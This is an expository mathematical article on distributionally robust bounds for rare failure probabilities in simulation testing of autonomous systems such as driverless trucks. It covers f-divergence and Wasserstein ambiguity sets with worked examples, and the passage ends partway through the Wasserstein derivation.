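# Distributionally robust bounds on rare failure probabilities

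## Failure probability and the disturbance model behind it

A distributionally robust bound on a failure probability is the highest failure probability a system has under any of a stated set of probability models of its environment. Engineers who test automated agents such as aircraft controllers or driverless trucks in simulation usually use a single model of conditions such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other drivers. The simulated failure rate depends on this model, strongly so for rare failures, and there is usually little data to show which model is right. To account for this uncertainty, the bound covers a set of models close to the original one.

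### From a policy to a failure probability

In a simulated test, a policy (the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions) runs in a simulator, which computes how the world responds. Randomness enters through the disturbance trajectory $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, the full sequence of random inputs from the environment during one episode. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) hold the system and its environment fixed, so only the disturbances differ between runs. The simulator is then a function from disturbance trajectories to state trajectories, and each $x$ determines whether a failure occurs. The failure set $A$ contains every $x$ that leads to a failure.

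To get a probability, the analyst also needs a nominal model $P_0$, a probability distribution over disturbance trajectories, which may come from data or from expert judgement. The nominal failure probability is

$$p_0 = P_0(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\mathbf{1}_A(x)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise. The agent and the simulator determine $A$; the analyst's view of the environment determines $P_0$. Retraining the policy changes $A$ and leaves the wind alone.

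A current industrial case has exactly this form. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial trucking planner while another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck. Their disturbance is an error, at each time step, in the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle, and a failure is a collision. Their $P_0$ is Gaussian with mean zero, and its standard deviation grows with distance: $0.02x + 1$ along the road and $0.00625y + 0.2$ across it. (The spread therefore depends on what the truck does, but one can take the standardised noise as the disturbance and leave the scaling to the simulator.)

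In a toy system with the same structure, an episode consists of 100 gusts, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, and the controller fails when their sum exceeds 47.53. The sum has standard deviation 10, so $X = (x_1 + \dots + x_{100})/10$ is also $N(0,1)$, and failure means $X > 4.753$. The failure probability is therefore $p_0 \approx 10^{-6}$, or about one failure in a million episodes.

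### Sampling error and model error

Most failure sets have no formula, so analysts estimate $p_0$ by running $n$ episodes with disturbances drawn from $P_0$ and computing the fraction that fail. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, describe this direct Monte Carlo method as inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. Its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n p_0}$, so reducing that error to 10% in the gust example takes a hundred million episodes. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in about 26 hours, a pace at which a hundred million would take about 150 years. They saw no collisions, but if the true collision probability were 0.0015, that would still happen about one time in twenty, so their result is weak evidence about any smaller probability.

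All of this is sampling error, which more computation or more efficient sampling can reduce. Importance sampling, for example, draws dangerous disturbances more often than $P_0$ would, then reweights the results to correct for this. But all these methods converge to $P_0(A)$. If the real environment follows some other distribution $P^*$, the quantity of interest is $P^*(A)$, and running more episodes does not reduce the difference between $P_0(A)$ and $P^*(A)$.

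Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, make the same distinction for simulations in general. More runs reduce the simulation error but not the error in the input distributions, which can be much larger and which only more real-world data can reduce. They also set aside errors in how the simulator abstracts the system. In the notation used here, wrong physics gives a wrong $A$, and varying $P_0$ does not correct it.

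How much can a small error in $P_0$ matter? Suppose that each gust has mean 0.05 and not 0, a twentieth of a standard deviation. The sum then has mean 5, $X$ has mean 0.5, and

$$P(X > 4.753) = P(Z > 4.253) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad Z \sim N(0,1).$$

The error raises the failure probability more than tenfold, but it raises the probability of a common event such as $X > 0$ only from 0.50 to 0.69. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) explain in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* that rare-event estimates are generally sensitive to the assumed distribution because its tails determine them.

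Dependence between gusts is harder to detect than an error in the mean, and it raises the failure probability more. If every gust keeps its $N(0,1)$ distribution but each pair has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the sum nearly doubles, from 100 to 199, and the failure probability rises to about $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$, or 380 times $p_0$. A faint breeze with standard deviation 0.1 that stayed constant throughout each episode would produce this correlation.

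Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's sensors. They set their Gaussian noise model as a requirement and argue that a sensor which meets it injects disturbances no larger than the model's, so the real system should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for the size of the errors at each step, but it leaves out the correlation between errors over time. In the gust example, if the standard deviation of every gust is reduced to 0.9 and the correlation stays at 0.01, each gust is milder than in the nominal model, but the failure probability is still about 90 times $p_0$.

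The distribution of the individual gusts matters too. Huang, Lam and Liu (2023), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the probability that a sum of independent terms exceeds a high level, as in the gust example, when the analyst has no information about the far tail of each term. For light tails, such as the normal, the resulting error is small, because the sum exceeds the level through many small contributions. (Given a failure in the gust example, the average gust is only about half a standard deviation.) For heavy tails, where large values are much more common, one or a few enormous terms push the sum over the level, so cutting the tail off too early loses almost the whole probability. In their experiments, resampling the observed data vastly understated the uncertainty in heavy-tailed cases, even with a sample size approaching the inverse of the target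 probability.

### The worst case over a set of models

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, separate uncertainty about a model's parameters, for which statisticians have confidence intervals, from the possibility that the model itself is wrong. For the latter they take the worst model in a neighbourhood of the reference one. Choose a discrepancy $D(Q, P_0)$, a number that is zero when $Q = P_0$ and grows as $Q$ departs from it, and a radius $\delta \ge 0$. The ambiguity set and the worst-case failure probability are

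$$\mathcal{U}_\delta = \{Q : D(Q, P_0) \le \delta\}, \qquad q = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\delta} Q(A).$$

The supremum $q$ is the smallest number that $Q(A)$ does not exceed for any $Q$ in the set. At $\delta = 0$ the set contains only $P_0$, so $q = p_0$, and $q$ never decreases as $\delta$ grows. If the true distribution $P^*$ lies in $\mathcal{U}_\delta$, then $P^*(A) \le q$. We don't need to know which distribution in the set is the true one, or even which family it comes from.

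The bound is guaranteed only if the set contains the true model. In *Applied Robust Performance Analysis for Actuarial Applications*, Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2017) aim for a $\delta$ just large enough to meet this condition, since a larger set only loosens the bound. Because the true model is unknown, choosing $\delta$ is itself a statistical problem.

The worst case here is taken over probability distributions, not over individual disturbances. Searches for a single bad disturbance are also common, and Corso and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Falsification looks for any $x$ in $A$, while most-likely-failure analysis looks for the $x$ in $A$ with the highest density under $P_0$. In the gust example, the most likely failure is a run of 100 gusts all just above 0.4753. This is useful to know because it shows that a steady push of less than half a standard deviation can cause a failure.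 But that exact sequence has probability zero under $P_0$, and finding it does not give the failure probability. Warner and colleagues ran two targeted searches of 300 episodes each, in which 94.6% and 3.1% of episodes ended in a collision. The search algorithms chose the disturbances, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash under the noise model, let alone on a road.

Instead of taking the worst case, a Bayesian analyst puts a prior distribution on the uncertain parameters, updates it on data and averages the failure probability over the resulting posterior. The family of distributions can also be uncertain. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) describes Bayesian model averaging, which handles this by weighting each family in a predetermined list by its posterior probability. If the analyst can defend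 the prior, the average is arguably the better answer, because it is a probability of failure rather than an upper bound on one.

When failures are rare, however, the average failure probability is very sensitive to the prior. Suppose that the mean gust is unknown and has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Averaging over this prior makes $X$ normal with variance 1.25, and the failure probability is $1.06 \times 10^{-5}$. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$, more than 35 times as high. An ambiguity set needs no prior, but using one doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because the analyst still has to choose $\delta$ and $D$.

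### Measuring how far apart two models are

Most of the literature measures the discrepancy between two models with either an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that the models assign to the same trajectories, while a Wasserstein distance measures how far trajectories would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's.

The f-divergences rest on the likelihood ratio $L(x) = dQ/dP_0(x)$, the density of the alternative distribution divided by that of the nominal model. A value of $L(x) = 3$ means that $x$ is three times as likely under $Q$ as under $P_0$. The ratio averages to 1 under $P_0$, and it converts nominal probabilities into alternative ones:

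$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(x)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)] = p_0 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(x) \mid A].$$

The failure probability therefore changes by a factor exactly equal to the average likelihood ratio over the failure set. For gusts with mean 0.05, the likelihood ratio is $L = \exp(0.5X - 0.125)$. It is close to 1 for typical episodes, but 9.5 at the edge of the failure set and larger beyond, which is why the average over the failure set is about 10.5.

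Given a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the f-divergence is

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(L(x))].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, uses $f(t) = t \log t$ and equals the average of $\log L$ under $Q$. The chi-squared divergence uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, which penalizes large values of $L$ much more heavily. Total variation uses $f(t) = \lvert t - 1 \rvert / 2$ and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P_0$ assign to the same event. KL and chi-squared are infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P_0$.

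The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance between trajectories, here the ordinary Euclidean one. A coupling $\pi$ of $P_0$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of two trajectories $x$ and $y$ in which $x$ follows $P_0$ and $y$ follows $Q$; one can think of it as a plan for carrying probability mass from each $x$ to some $y$. The distance of order $r$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_r(P_0, Q) = \inf_\pi \left( \mathbb{E}_\pi \lVert x - y \rVert^r \right)^{1/r}.$$

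Order 1 measures the average length of the moves. Order 2 measures their root mean square length, which gives more weight to a few long moves. Order infinity is the smallest $c$ for which some plan moves no mass further than $c$. Since $W_1 \le W_2 \le W_\infty$, a ball of given radius is largest for order 1.

Two wrong models of the gusts show how much the choice matters. In the shifted model, every gust has mean 0.05. In a second model, with rare storms, one episode in a thousand has 10 added to every gust, and the other episodes are nominal.

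| | Every gust has mean 0.05 | One episode in 1,000 has 10 added to every gust |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | $1.05 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| KL divergence | 0.125 | 5.0 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.28 | about $10^{4337}$ |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.5 | about 3 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.5 | 100 |

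The stormy model is closer to the nominal model than the shifted one is in total variation and order-1 Wasserstein distance, although it fails about a hundred times as often. It is further away by every other measure in the table, and vastly further by chi-squared. A discrepancy can also be large when the trajectories barely change. If an instrument rounds each gust to the nearest 0.01, no trajectory moves by more than 0.05, yet the KL divergence is infinite because the rounded values have probability zero under a continuous $P_0$. An analyst who chooses a discrepancy therefore decides which kinds of error to guard against, even before choosing a radius.

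### Where the idea comes from

Control theorists and economists arrived at worst cases over relative entropy through an identity that Atar and colleagues put at the start of their paper. For a bounded cost $g$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[e^{g}] = \sup_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[g] - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0) \right\}.$$

The left side is an exponentially weighted cost under the nominal model alone. The right side is the worst average cost over all models, minus a penalty for differing from the nominal one. A controller that keeps the left side small therefore has some protection against a wrong model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used similar ideas to study decisions by people who do not fully trust their model of the economy. Atar and colleagues add that the identity works for ordinary probabilities but is of little use for rare ones, so they used a different divergence.

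Operations researchers came to the problem from optimisation, and their name for it, distributionally robust optimisation, is now the usual one. Birghila and colleagues trace the sets of distributions they used. Jagannathan (1977) used distributions with given first two moments, and Shapiro and Kleywegt (2002) used mixtures of finitely many models. In 2007, Calafiore used KL balls, and Pflug and Wozabal used Wasserstein balls.

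In finance, the same construction became a way to measure model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a wrong model. Breuer and Csiszar (2013), in *Measuring Model Risk*, define a portfolio's model risk as the maximum expected loss over all distributions within some divergence of an estimated one. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, likewise find the largest error in a risk measurement that a constrained deviation from a baseline model could cause.

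Simulation specialists took up the rare-event version late. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) note that standard rare-event methods require an exactly specified distribution. They believe theirs is the first efficient Monte Carlo method for rare-event probabilities without this requirement. They consider distributions in an order-2 Wasserstein ball around a standard normal distribution and assume the failure set is convex, a setting that includes the gust example.

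## The worst case over an f-divergence ball

An f-divergence ball contains every distribution $Q$ of disturbance trajectories with $D_f(Q \,\|\, P_0) \le \delta$. The highest failure probability in the ball is the root of an equation in one unknown, and the only inputs to the equation are $p_0$ and $\delta$. This holds even in the gust example, where the distributions are over a 100-dimensional space and, if the controller is a trained network, nobody may be able to describe its failure set.

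### Reducing the problem to two numbers

Take any $Q$ in the ball, with likelihood ratio $L$. Its divergence from the nominal model splits into an average over the failure set $A$ and an average over its complement $A^c$:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P_0) = p_0\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(L) \mid A] + (1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(L) \mid A^c].$$

Since $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality applies: the average of $f(L)$ over a region is at least $f$ of the average of $L$ there. The average of $L$ is $Q(A)/p_0$ over the failure set and $(1-Q(A))/(1-p_0)$ over the rest. With $q$ for $Q(A)$, this gives

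$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P_0) \;\ge\; d_f(q \,\|\, p_0) := p_0\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right) + (1-p_0)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right).$$

The right side depends on $Q$ only through its failure probability. It is attainable, because replacing $L$ by its average on $A$ and its average off $A$ gives a distribution with the same failure probability whose divergence equals the right side. So among distributions with failure probability $q$, the divergence is smallest when the likelihood ratio is constant on $A$ and constant off $A$.

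The function $d_f(q \,\|\, p_0)$ is zero at $q = p_0$ and rises as $q$ moves above $p_0$. The worst-case failure probability is therefore the $q > p_0$ that uses up the whole radius:

$$p_0\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right) + (1-p_0)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right) = \delta.$$

If a failure probability of $q = 1$ requires a divergence of at most $\delta$, the worst case is 1 and the bound is uninformative. For KL, this happens once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_0)$, which is about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million failure.

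Information theorists know the inequality as a case of data processing, because reducing a trajectory to one bit, failed or not, cannot increase the divergence between two models. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) derives it for any measurable set $A$. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) calls $d_f$ the binary f-divergence and works with its generalised inverse, which is the map from $\delta$ to $q$ used here. Birghila and colleagues reach the same equation with Lagrange multipliers. At their optimum, $\mathbf{1}_A + \lambda_2 = \lambda_1 f'(L)$ for two constants $\lambda_1 > 0$ and $\lambda_2$. The left side takes only two values and $f'$ is strictly increasing, so $L$ also takes only two values.

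### What drops out of the equation

The number of gusts and the size of the network affect the bound only through $p_0$, because the worst-case distribution can raise the probability of $A$ directly, whatever shape $A$ has. This makes the bound easy to apply to a learned agent, because an analyst who can estimate $p_0$ by simulation doesn't need gradients, convexity or a description of the failure set.

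Dimension still affects the bound through the radius. A mean of 0.05 in a single gust gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and the same error in all 100 independent gusts gives 0.125. A radius that allows for a given error at each step therefore has to grow with the length of the episode.

The simplification does the most harm when choosing between controllers. Suppose that a second controller fails when the alternating sum $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - \dots - x_{100}$ exceeds 47.53. Under the nominal model this sum has the same distribution as the plain one, so $p_0$ is again $10^{-6}$, and every f-divergence ball gives the two controllers the same worst-case failure probability. But if every gust has mean 0.05, the shifts cancel in the alternating sum and the second controller still fails once in a million episodes, while the original one fails more than ten times as often.

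Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the general version for KL. Any decision that minimises the nominal probability of a bad event also minimises its worst-case probability, and the converse holds unless the radius is so large that every decision has a worst-case probability of 1. They consider this an advantage because the robust problem is then no harder than the ordinary one. Hu, Hong and So (2013) study the same kind of problem for ambiguity sets built from the likelihood ratio. A review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), describes a less welcome example from machine learning, a proof that training a classifier against an f-divergence set yields the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, with no added robustness. The two-number argument covers this case too, because a classifier's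 error rate is the probability of an event. An f-divergence ball can therefore give an upper bound on an agent's failure probability, but it can't show that one agent is more robust than another.

### Total variation, chi-squared and KL

For total variation, with $f(t) = |t-1|/2$, each of the two terms equals $(q-p_0)/2$, so

$$q = p_0 + \delta,$$

up to a maximum of 1. For chi-squared, with $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, the terms add up to $(q-p_0)^2/\big(p_0(1-p_0)\big)$, and

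$$q = p_0 + \sqrt{\delta\, p_0 (1-p_0)},$$

again up to 1. KL has no such closed form. Its equation is

$$q \log\frac{q}{p_0} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p_0} = \delta,$$

and because the left side increases in $q$ above $p_0$, bisection finds the root. Hu and Hong's duality argument gives the same number as a minimum over one variable,

$$q = \inf_{a > 0}\; \left\{ a \log\!\big(1 + p_0(e^{1/a} - 1)\big) + a\delta \right\},$$

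which follows from the exponential identity that control theorists use. Any $a > 0$ gives a valid upper bound here, so a search that stops early errs on the safe side.

With $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the three balls give very different answers:

| | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case failure probability $q$ | $1.00 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.57 \times 10^{-3}$ |
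| Likelihood ratio on $A$ | 10,001 | 101 | 1,572 |
| Likelihood ratio off $A$ | 0.9900 | 0.9999 | 0.9984 |
| Largest mean gust that the ball allows | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0141 |

A radius of 0.01 describes a different amount of error in each column, so having the lowest bound does not make chi-squared the best choice. The last row shows this for one simple error, the same shift in the mean of every gust. The total variation ball has the highest bound by far, yet it allows the smallest shift. A fair comparison would give each ball the radius it needs to contain the same wrong model.

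A radius copied from another source is safe to use only with that source's $f$, because sources can scale a divergence of the same name differently. *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) defines variation distance with $f(t) = |t-1|$, twice the function used here, so a radius of 0.01 on its scale adds only 0.005 to $p_0$. Some families of divergences include chi-squared with a factor of one half, and on that scale a radius of 0.01 gives $q \approx 1.42 \times 10^{-4}$.

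In all three cases $q$ rises with $p_0$, so an upper confidence limit on $p_0$ gives an upper limit on the bound. Warner and colleagues simulated 2,000 episodes without a collision, which gives an upper confidence limit of 0.0015 on the collision probability. At $\delta = 0.01$, the upper limit on the bound is then 0.0054 under chi-squared, 0.0097 under KL and 0.0115 under total variation. Using the raw estimate of zero would be wrong, because it would make the chi-squared and KL bounds zero for any radius.

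The equation can also be solved for $p_0$ with $q$ fixed at a required level. The solution is the perturbed risk level, the highest nominal failure probability the agent can have and still meet the requirement. For example, keeping the chi-squared worst case below $10^{-4}$ at $\delta = 0.01$ requires a $p_0$ of at most $9.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Jiang and Guan derive this level for general f-divergences, with closed forms for chi-squared and variation distance. They study chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, and show that the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary one under the nominal model at a stricter level. Hu and Hong warn that under KL the stricter level can be extremely small when the radius is much larger than the required failure probability.

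### How the bound changes as failures become rarer

The differences in the table come from how much each divergence increases when probability moves into a rare event. Moving a mass $m$ into an event of probability $p_0$ makes the likelihood ratio there about $t = m/p_0$ and adds about $p_0 f(t)$ to the divergence, or $f(t)/t$ per unit of mass. For chi-squared, the increase per unit is about $t$, so it rises steeply as the event becomes rarer. For KL it is about $\log t$, which rises slowly, and for total variation it never exceeds one half.

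When $f(t)/t$ grows without limit, $q$ tends to zero with $p_0$. The term for the complement then vanishes, since $f(1) = 0$, and the equation reduces to $p_0 f(q/p_0) \approx \delta$. This gives the rate that Birghila and colleagues prove:

$$q \sim p_0\, f^{-1}(\delta/p_0) \quad \text{as } p_0 \to 0,$$

where $f^{-1}$ is the inverse of $f$ on values above 1. Their theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and strictly convex, that it grows roughly like a power of $t$, and that $f'(1) = 0$. The last condition costs nothing, because adding a multiple of $t - 1$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged.

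It does affect accuracy, though. With $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, which satisfies the condition, the rate gives $1{,}572\,p_0$ in the example, which matches the exact answer to four digits. With $f(t) = t \log t$, which defines the same KL divergence, it gives $1{,}383\,p_0$. The cruder approximation $\delta/\log(\delta/p_0)$ gives $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, about 30% below the true worst case. Because these errors underestimate the worst case, the rate is best used for understanding how the bound behaves, and the exact equation for reporting a number.

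For the power divergences, with $f(t) = (t^{\alpha}-1)/(\alpha-1)$ and $\alpha > 1$, the rate is

$$q \sim \big((\alpha-1)\delta\big)^{1/\alpha}\, p_0^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

Chi-squared is the case $\alpha = 2$, in which $q$ falls as the square root of $p_0$. A higher $\alpha$ brings the exponent of $p_0$ closer to 1, and at $\alpha = 3$ the example gives $q \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Under KL, $q$ falls only like $\delta/\log(1/p_0)$. If engineers cut the nominal failure probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ and keep $\delta$ at 0.01, the chi-squared bound falls by a factor of about a thousand and the KL bound by a factor of three. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, attribute this weakness to the fact that KL measures the mean of the log-likelihood ratio, whereas rare events depend on all its moments. They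 use Rényi divergences to define their own sets.

Birghila and colleagues apply the power rate to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. In their fitted model, the probability that a claim exceeds $x$ falls like $x^{-2.03}$ for large $x$, so doubling $x$ divides it by about 4.1. In the worst case over a power-divergence ball of order 2.86, it falls like $x^{-1.32}$, and doubling $x$ divides it by only 2.5. Over a KL ball, the worst-case probability would fall like $1/\log x$, slower than any power. They chose the order 2.86 so that the worst-case exponent would match one end of a 95% confidence interval for the fitted exponent. The worst-case curve lies close to the confidence limits because of this choice, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

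When $f(t)/t$ levels off at a finite constant $c$, making the failure rarer stops helping. The price of moving mass into $A$ never rises above $c$, so a fixed radius always buys a fixed amount. In the limit $q$ tends to the positive number $\ell$ that solves

$$c\,\ell + f(1-\ell) = \delta.$$

Birghila and colleagues' proposition has a minus sign before $f(1-\ell)$, but the proof in their appendix shows that it should be a plus. For the squared Hellinger distance, with $f(t) = (\sqrt{t} - 1)^2$, the solution is $\ell = \delta - \delta^2/4$, or 0.00998 at $\delta = 0.01$. This distance is different from the power divergences above, which Birghila and colleagues call Hellinger divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the two models' KL divergences from their average, gives 0.0144. For total variation the limit is $\delta$ itself. With any of these balls and a radius of 0.01, the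 bound can't fall much below one failure in a hundred episodes, however much performance improves under the nominal model.

### What the worst-case distribution looks like

The two values of the likelihood ratio determine the worst-case distribution completely:

$$Q^* = q\, P_0(\,\cdot \mid A) + (1-q)\, P_0(\,\cdot \mid A^c).$$

Under $Q^*$, an episode fails with probability $q$, and its trajectory follows the nominal model conditional on whether it fails. $Q^*$ therefore changes the proportion of failures but not the distribution of trajectories within failures or within successes. For KL, $Q^*$ is also an exponential tilt of the nominal model, with density proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\mathbf{1}_A(x)/a}$, where $p$ is the nominal density and $a$ is the minimiser in Hu and Hong's formula (about 0.136 in the example).

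Total variation is an exception because its $f$ is not strictly convex. Any distribution that takes a mass of $\delta$ from outside $A$ and puts it anywhere inside $A$ is equally bad. These distributions include $Q^*$, but also one that concentrates the extra mass on a tiny part of $A$.

$Q^*$ is hard to believe as a description of wind. Under KL, an episode with $X$ just below 4.753 is slightly less likely than in the nominal model, and one with $X$ just above is 1,572 times as likely. The jump is at the point where this controller fails, so retraining would move it, and nothing in the atmosphere changes there. Ordinary modelling errors, such as a shift in the mean gust, change the likelihood ratio smoothly. The largest such shift that fits in the same KL ball only doubles the failure probability, to $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$.

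The objection is weaker when people produce the disturbances. A hostile driver, or an attacker who has studied the controller, could aim at its failure set, and then a disturbance distribution that depends on the agent makes sense. Even then, $Q^*$ is an odd model of an attacker, who would have no reason to keep the failures in their nominal proportions.

Statistically, however, $Q^*$ is hard to refute. Its successful episodes have exactly the nominal distribution, so in a record of real flights without a failure, the means, variances and correlations of the gusts all agree with the nominal model. The only evidence against $Q^*$ is the absence of failures. At $q = 0.00157$, the probability of seeing no failures under $Q^*$ falls below 5% only after about 1,900 real episodes. Excluding $Q^*$ sooner requires knowledge about the physical process, such as a limit on how sharply the likelihood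 ratio can change. An f-divergence cannot account for that knowledge because it does not depend on which trajectories are close together.

### The two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric, and swapping its arguments gives a different ball. The forward version, used so far, limits $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0)$, the average of $\log L$ under the alternative model. The reverse version limits $\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, Q)$, the average of $-\log L$ under the nominal one. It is also an f-divergence, with $f(t) = -\log t + t - 1$, so the two-number equation applies to it:

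$$p_0 \log\frac{p_0}{q} + (1-p_0)\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-q} = \delta.$$

For a rare failure, the factor $p_0$ makes the first term negligible, even when the probability of $A$ is multiplied by ten thousand. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the mass removed from the other trajectories. As $p_0 \to 0$, the worst case tends to $1 - e^{-\delta}$. At $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.01$ it is $9.96 \times 10^{-3}$, more than six times the forward KL bound and almost the same as the total variation bound.

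In the stormy model, one episode in a thousand has 10 added to every gust. Its forward KL divergence from the nominal model is 5.0, but its reverse divergence is only 0.001. A reverse ball of radius 0.01 therefore contains it, while a forward ball would need a radius 500 times as large. An analyst worried about rare conditions missing from the nominal model may well want the reverse ball, but its bound stays near $\delta$ however good the agent is.

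There is also a statistical case for the reverse direction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey with the same title as the review, calls the reverse ball the likelihood ambiguity set. If the possible disturbances form a discrete set and the nominal model consists of their observed frequencies, the ball contains exactly the distributions under which the observed data have at least a given likelihood. According to the survey, this correspondence does not extend easily to continuous disturbances such as gusts.

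### Disturbances that the nominal model rules out

If $P_0$ gives an event probability zero, so does every $Q$ in a forward KL or chi-squared ball, because the divergence needed to put any fixed positive mass on the event tends to infinity as $p_0$ shrinks to zero. This property is called absolute continuity of $Q$ with respect to $P_0$, and the 2024 survey shows that it holds whenever $f$ grows faster than linearly. Reverse KL instead requires $Q$ to give positive probability to every event that $P_0$ does.

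In their general form, total variation, reverse KL and other divergences with linear growth stay finite when $Q$ puts some mass on trajectories that are impossible under $P_0$, so the ball excludes such a $Q$ only if it is defined to. According to the survey, much of the literature follows a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues and restricts the ball to absolutely continuous distributions. The restriction doesn't change $q$ when $p_0$ is positive, because $Q^*$ satisfies it. If $p_0$ is zero, the restricted total variation ball gives $q = 0$ and the unrestricted one gives $q = \delta$.

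Models give probability zero to more events than one might expect. A traffic model in which no car ever drives on the wrong side of the road gives probability zero to every collision with such a car, and a KL bound of any radius makes no allowance for these collisions. Dependence between gusts can also put a model outside every ball, even if each gust is ordinary on its own. Suppose the wind is constant within an episode, so a single draw from $N(0,1)$ sets all 100 gusts. The controller then fails in 32% of episodes. But 100 identical gusts have probability zero under independent continuous draws, so no forward KL or chi-squared ball around the independent model contains this one.

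If the nominal model resamples recorded trajectories and none of them includes a failure, both $p_0$ and the KL bound are zero. Jiang and Guan point out that a density estimate can avoid this by placing a normal distribution around each data point, which gives every region positive probability. The bound is then positive, but $p_0$ depends on the width and tail decay of those distributions, which the analyst has chosen without any data from the failure region.

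## The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution obtained from the nominal model by moving probability mass between trajectories, up to a limit on the total movement, where mass counts for more the further it moves. The worst case therefore depends on how near ordinary trajectories come to failure, which an f-divergence does not measure. Let $d(x,A)$ be the distance from a trajectory $x$ to the failure set $A$, with $d(x,A)=0$ if $x$ fails. In the gust example, the smallest change that makes an episode fail adds the same amount to every gust, and an episode that does not fail is at distance $4.753 - X$ from the failure set.

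### The enlarged failure set

In a ball of order $k$ and radius $\delta$, moving a mass $m$ over a distance $D$ costs $mD^k$, and the total cost may not exceed $\delta^k$. Every unit of mass that reaches the failure set raises the failure probability equally, however far it has come, so the budget goes furthest on the trajectories nearest to failure. The worst-case distribution moves all trajectories within some margin $u$ to the nearest edge of $A$ and leaves the others where they are. The margin is the distance at which the budget runs out:

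$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[d(x,A)^k\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x,A)\le u\}\right] = \delta^k.$$

The worst-case failure probability is then the nominal probability of an enlarged failure set:

$$q = P_0\big(d(x,A) \le u\big).$$

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves this for closed failure sets in very general spaces, including spaces of continuous-time paths. It limits the average cost itself, so its radius is $\delta^k$ in the notation used here. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) independently found a very similar duality result and published it a few days after that paper appeared, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

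To see why no distribution in the ball does worse, take any two trajectories $x$ and $y$ and any $u > 0$. Then

$$\mathbf{1}_A(y) \;\le\; \left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{u}\right)^{k} + \max\left\{0,\; 1-\left(\frac{d(x,A)}{u}\right)^{k}\right\}.$$

If $y$ fails, $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is at least $d(x,A)$, so the right side is at least 1. If $y$ does not fail, the left side is zero. Averaging over the cheapest plan for turning $P_0$ into $Q$ gives

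$$Q(A) \;\le\; \left(\frac{\delta}{u}\right)^{k} + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\max\left\{0,\; 1-\left(\frac{d(x,A)}{u}\right)^{k}\right\}\right].$$

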